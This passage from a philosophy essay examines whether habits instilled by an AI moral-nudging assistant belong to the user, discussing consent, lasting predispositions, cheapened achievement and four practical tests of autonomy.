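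A parent's licence doesn't cover every method either. Mele also imagines manipulators giving nasty values overnight to Mickey, a nice little boy. It seems unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next day, even though he was too young to be responsible for his earlier niceness. Philosophers such as Michael McKenna reply that all children start with values they did not choose, so Mickey's values are a matter of luck either way. That is true, but Mickey had already begun to learn from what happened when he was kind or unkind, and the manipulators erased that learning.

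Explanations alone often fail to change adults' habits, as they do with children. The woman may have known for years that she accuses people too quickly. That is a good reason for her to ask for training, but it does not justify her employer in training her secretly.

### Whether it helps that the habit lasts

Lara and Rodríguez-López want their assistant to leave users with stable capacities and predispositions. They think this helps its nudges respect autonomy, because such capacities let users criticise other people's moral views and their own.

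Settled habits can also be morally valuable. Ivanković and Kudlek cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that it is better never to think of killing anyone than to consider it and decide against it. They also discuss Lily Eva Frank's idea of "moral offloading", in which nudges handle some routine moral tasks and leave people more energy for difficult ones. If the woman no longer has to struggle with her temper, she can think harder about what her colleague has done.

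However, a lasting influence also does more harm if it is mistaken. An assistant that had made her slow to believe accusations might leave her doubting every junior employee who complained about a manager. She can argue with a prompt on a screen, but years later the habit will feel like her own good sense. It will also make her slow to accuse the assistant of misleading her.

Both arguments are right, but they concern different results of training. Lara and Rodríguez-López mention capacities and predispositions together, but their defence works better for capacities. A woman who has learned how to hear both sides can decide not to, just as someone who has had a boost in statistics can leave a percentage as it is. If she has acquired a predisposition, she will hear both sides automatically unless she stops herself. Six months of prompts would probably give her some of each. Designers could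 make the habit more flexible by including cases in which pausing is wrong, such as the attack on the intern, and by sometimes asking her why she is still waiting.

Ivanković and Kudlek consider a related worry, that nudges and social norms could strengthen each other until the nudges were no longer easy to resist. If everybody in the office used the same assistant, a person who made an accusation promptly might look unkind even when she was right. Ivanković and Kudlek answer that some rigidity is acceptable, since we want people to oppose slavery rigidly. But this applies to principles we have good reason to consider settled, and "always wait before accusing" isn't one of them.

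### Consent and nudging oneself

If the woman sticks a note saying "Ask him first" to her monitor, she is nudging herself. Ivanković and Kudlek think people can bind themselves to nudges from others in much the same way. They imagine someone who believes she ought to do more about poverty and accepts a nudge to help her do it. Even if she does not think about the poor each time she follows it, she is acting on a commitment she made for moral reasons. They call this "distant compliance".

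The economist Christian Schubert worries that nudges discourage active choice and so undermine the unity of a moral agent, an idea he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Ivanković and Kudlek reply that this standard is too demanding, because people already fail to live up to their principles all the time, and nudges in a few areas leave plenty of room for active choice elsewhere. Their reply is convincing for recycling but less so for a moral assistant, which is meant to improve the judgement that distant compliance lets people do without.

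Consent is not always enough, either. Lara argues that a person who agrees to a drug or an operation that directly changes her emotions is still passive in the process. But in education or cognitive therapy, she can think about the changes as they happen, reject some of them, or withdraw. He cites research on patients with electrodes in their brains who struggled to adopt a new self-image, some of whom became depressed. On this argument, six months of prompts have an advantage over surgery just because they work slowly.

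Slow change can be hard to notice. Suppose a woman agrees in January to prompts that teach her to distrust her first reactions. When the assistant asks in June whether she wants to continue, the training has already partly shaped the person who answers. Asking again is still worthwhile, but it would help if she had written down in January what she would regard as a bad result. She might have written that she wanted to stop accusing people unfairly, but did not want to become someone who keeps quiet about fraud. In June she could compare herself with the note.

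Self-nudging has its own risks. A woman who dislikes confrontation could set up reminders to hear people out and tell herself she was being fair. The habit would serve her unadmitted wish to avoid confrontation, even though nobody was manipulating her.

### Whether help makes it a lesser achievement

Some people would accept that the habit is hers and still give her less credit for it. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon and colleagues examine this objection, which critics usually raise against drugs in sport and study. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, says of cognitive enhancement that any credit belongs "to the pharmacist". The objection assumes that using an enhancer undermines the role of a person's own effort and ability in reaching a goal, and that the value of an achievement depends on that effort and ability. Riding a helicopter to the summit, for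 instance, is much less of an achievement than climbing the mountain.

Gordon and colleagues imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who are both quick to anger, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising until she becomes patient and honest. Beth takes a pill and ends up with the same character. Gordon and colleagues accept that the objection probably applies to Beth, because her pill is a "determinative" enhancer, which changes her character without any effort on her part. They deny that it applies to "adjunctive" enhancers, which help only if the person makes an effort herself, such as a pill that makes the moral lessons of a Tolstoy novel clearer to somebody who still has to read it. They class the Socratic assistant as adjunctive.

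When a nudge leads to a good decision, that decision may or may not be the user's own accomplishment. If the assistant asks a woman who is about to accuse a colleague whether she has heard his side, she still has to control her temper, talk to him and judge his answer. If it words a question so that her confidence collapses, she has accomplished very little by not accusing him.

A good question might also make her see the point immediately, without a struggle. Gordon and colleagues answer that praise may depend less on effort than on commitment to a worthwhile goal that requires some personal sacrifice. They mention Sartre's example of choosing between joining the French Resistance and staying at home to look after one's mother. A person could make that choice in an instant and still deserve praise for what she gave up. The woman also makes a sacrifice when she lets a colleague explain himself,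 because she gives up the pleasure of exposing him.

A trait can be someone's own even if she deserves no credit for it. Someone born placid deserves little praise for keeping her temper, but the placidity is hers. Credit also matters less than protecting other people from harm. Gordon and colleagues ask how many people should suffer while Alison slowly improves herself, and suggest that the answer is none. An innocent coworker would presumably rather avoid a false accusation than have his accuser learn restraint from making it.

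### Four practical tests

A designer cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of autonomy, but could check four things about a habit.

One test is whether the woman still pauses three months after losing the assistant. But a habit can last whatever values it serves, and one that surgeons had installed would pass the test easily. Failing the test doesn't prove that the pattern isn't hers either, since someone who forgets her friend's birthday without a reminder may still care about her friend.

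Another test is whether the habit transfers to new cases, such as a neighbour's noise. But prejudices also transfer to new cases. The test may also be too strict. Ivanković and Kudlek report that Emily McTernan, drawing on research in social psychology, argues that attempts to cultivate virtue rarely make people behave consistently in different situations. The training the user received from her father might therefore fail the test, as might the assistant's.

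Disclosure comes closest to Christman's theory. The company would show her which prompts she received, which ones it could have sent instead, who paid for the assistant and why. If she then wanted to get rid of the habit, it would be hard to call the habit hers. If she wanted to keep it, her approval might still be a result of the training. Researchers could also describe the method to people who had not been trained and ask whether they would accept it. If most of them refused while most trained users approved, either the training had distorted the users' judgement or it had taught them something valuable, but the comparison would not show which.

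The remaining test is whether she can criticise the habit and would drop it if she came across a good reason to. She could try to make the best case against pausing and say when she would not do it, which would catch a habit that had become a reflex. Researchers can only test whether she would drop it with the reasons they think of. The test should not require that she can drop the habit at will. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could not do otherwise than protest against the Church, and few people conclude that his convictions belonged to somebody else.

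A habit that passed all four tests would very probably be hers, but this would not excuse how she acquired it. Suppose the woman whose employer paid for hidden wording learns the truth, is furious, thinks it over for a month and decides that she is better off hearing people out. The habit is now her own, but her employer still manipulated her. Likewise, someone whose school beat her for speaking her parents' language may come to write poetry in the language it forced on her, and the poems are her own even though the school was wrong to treat her that way.
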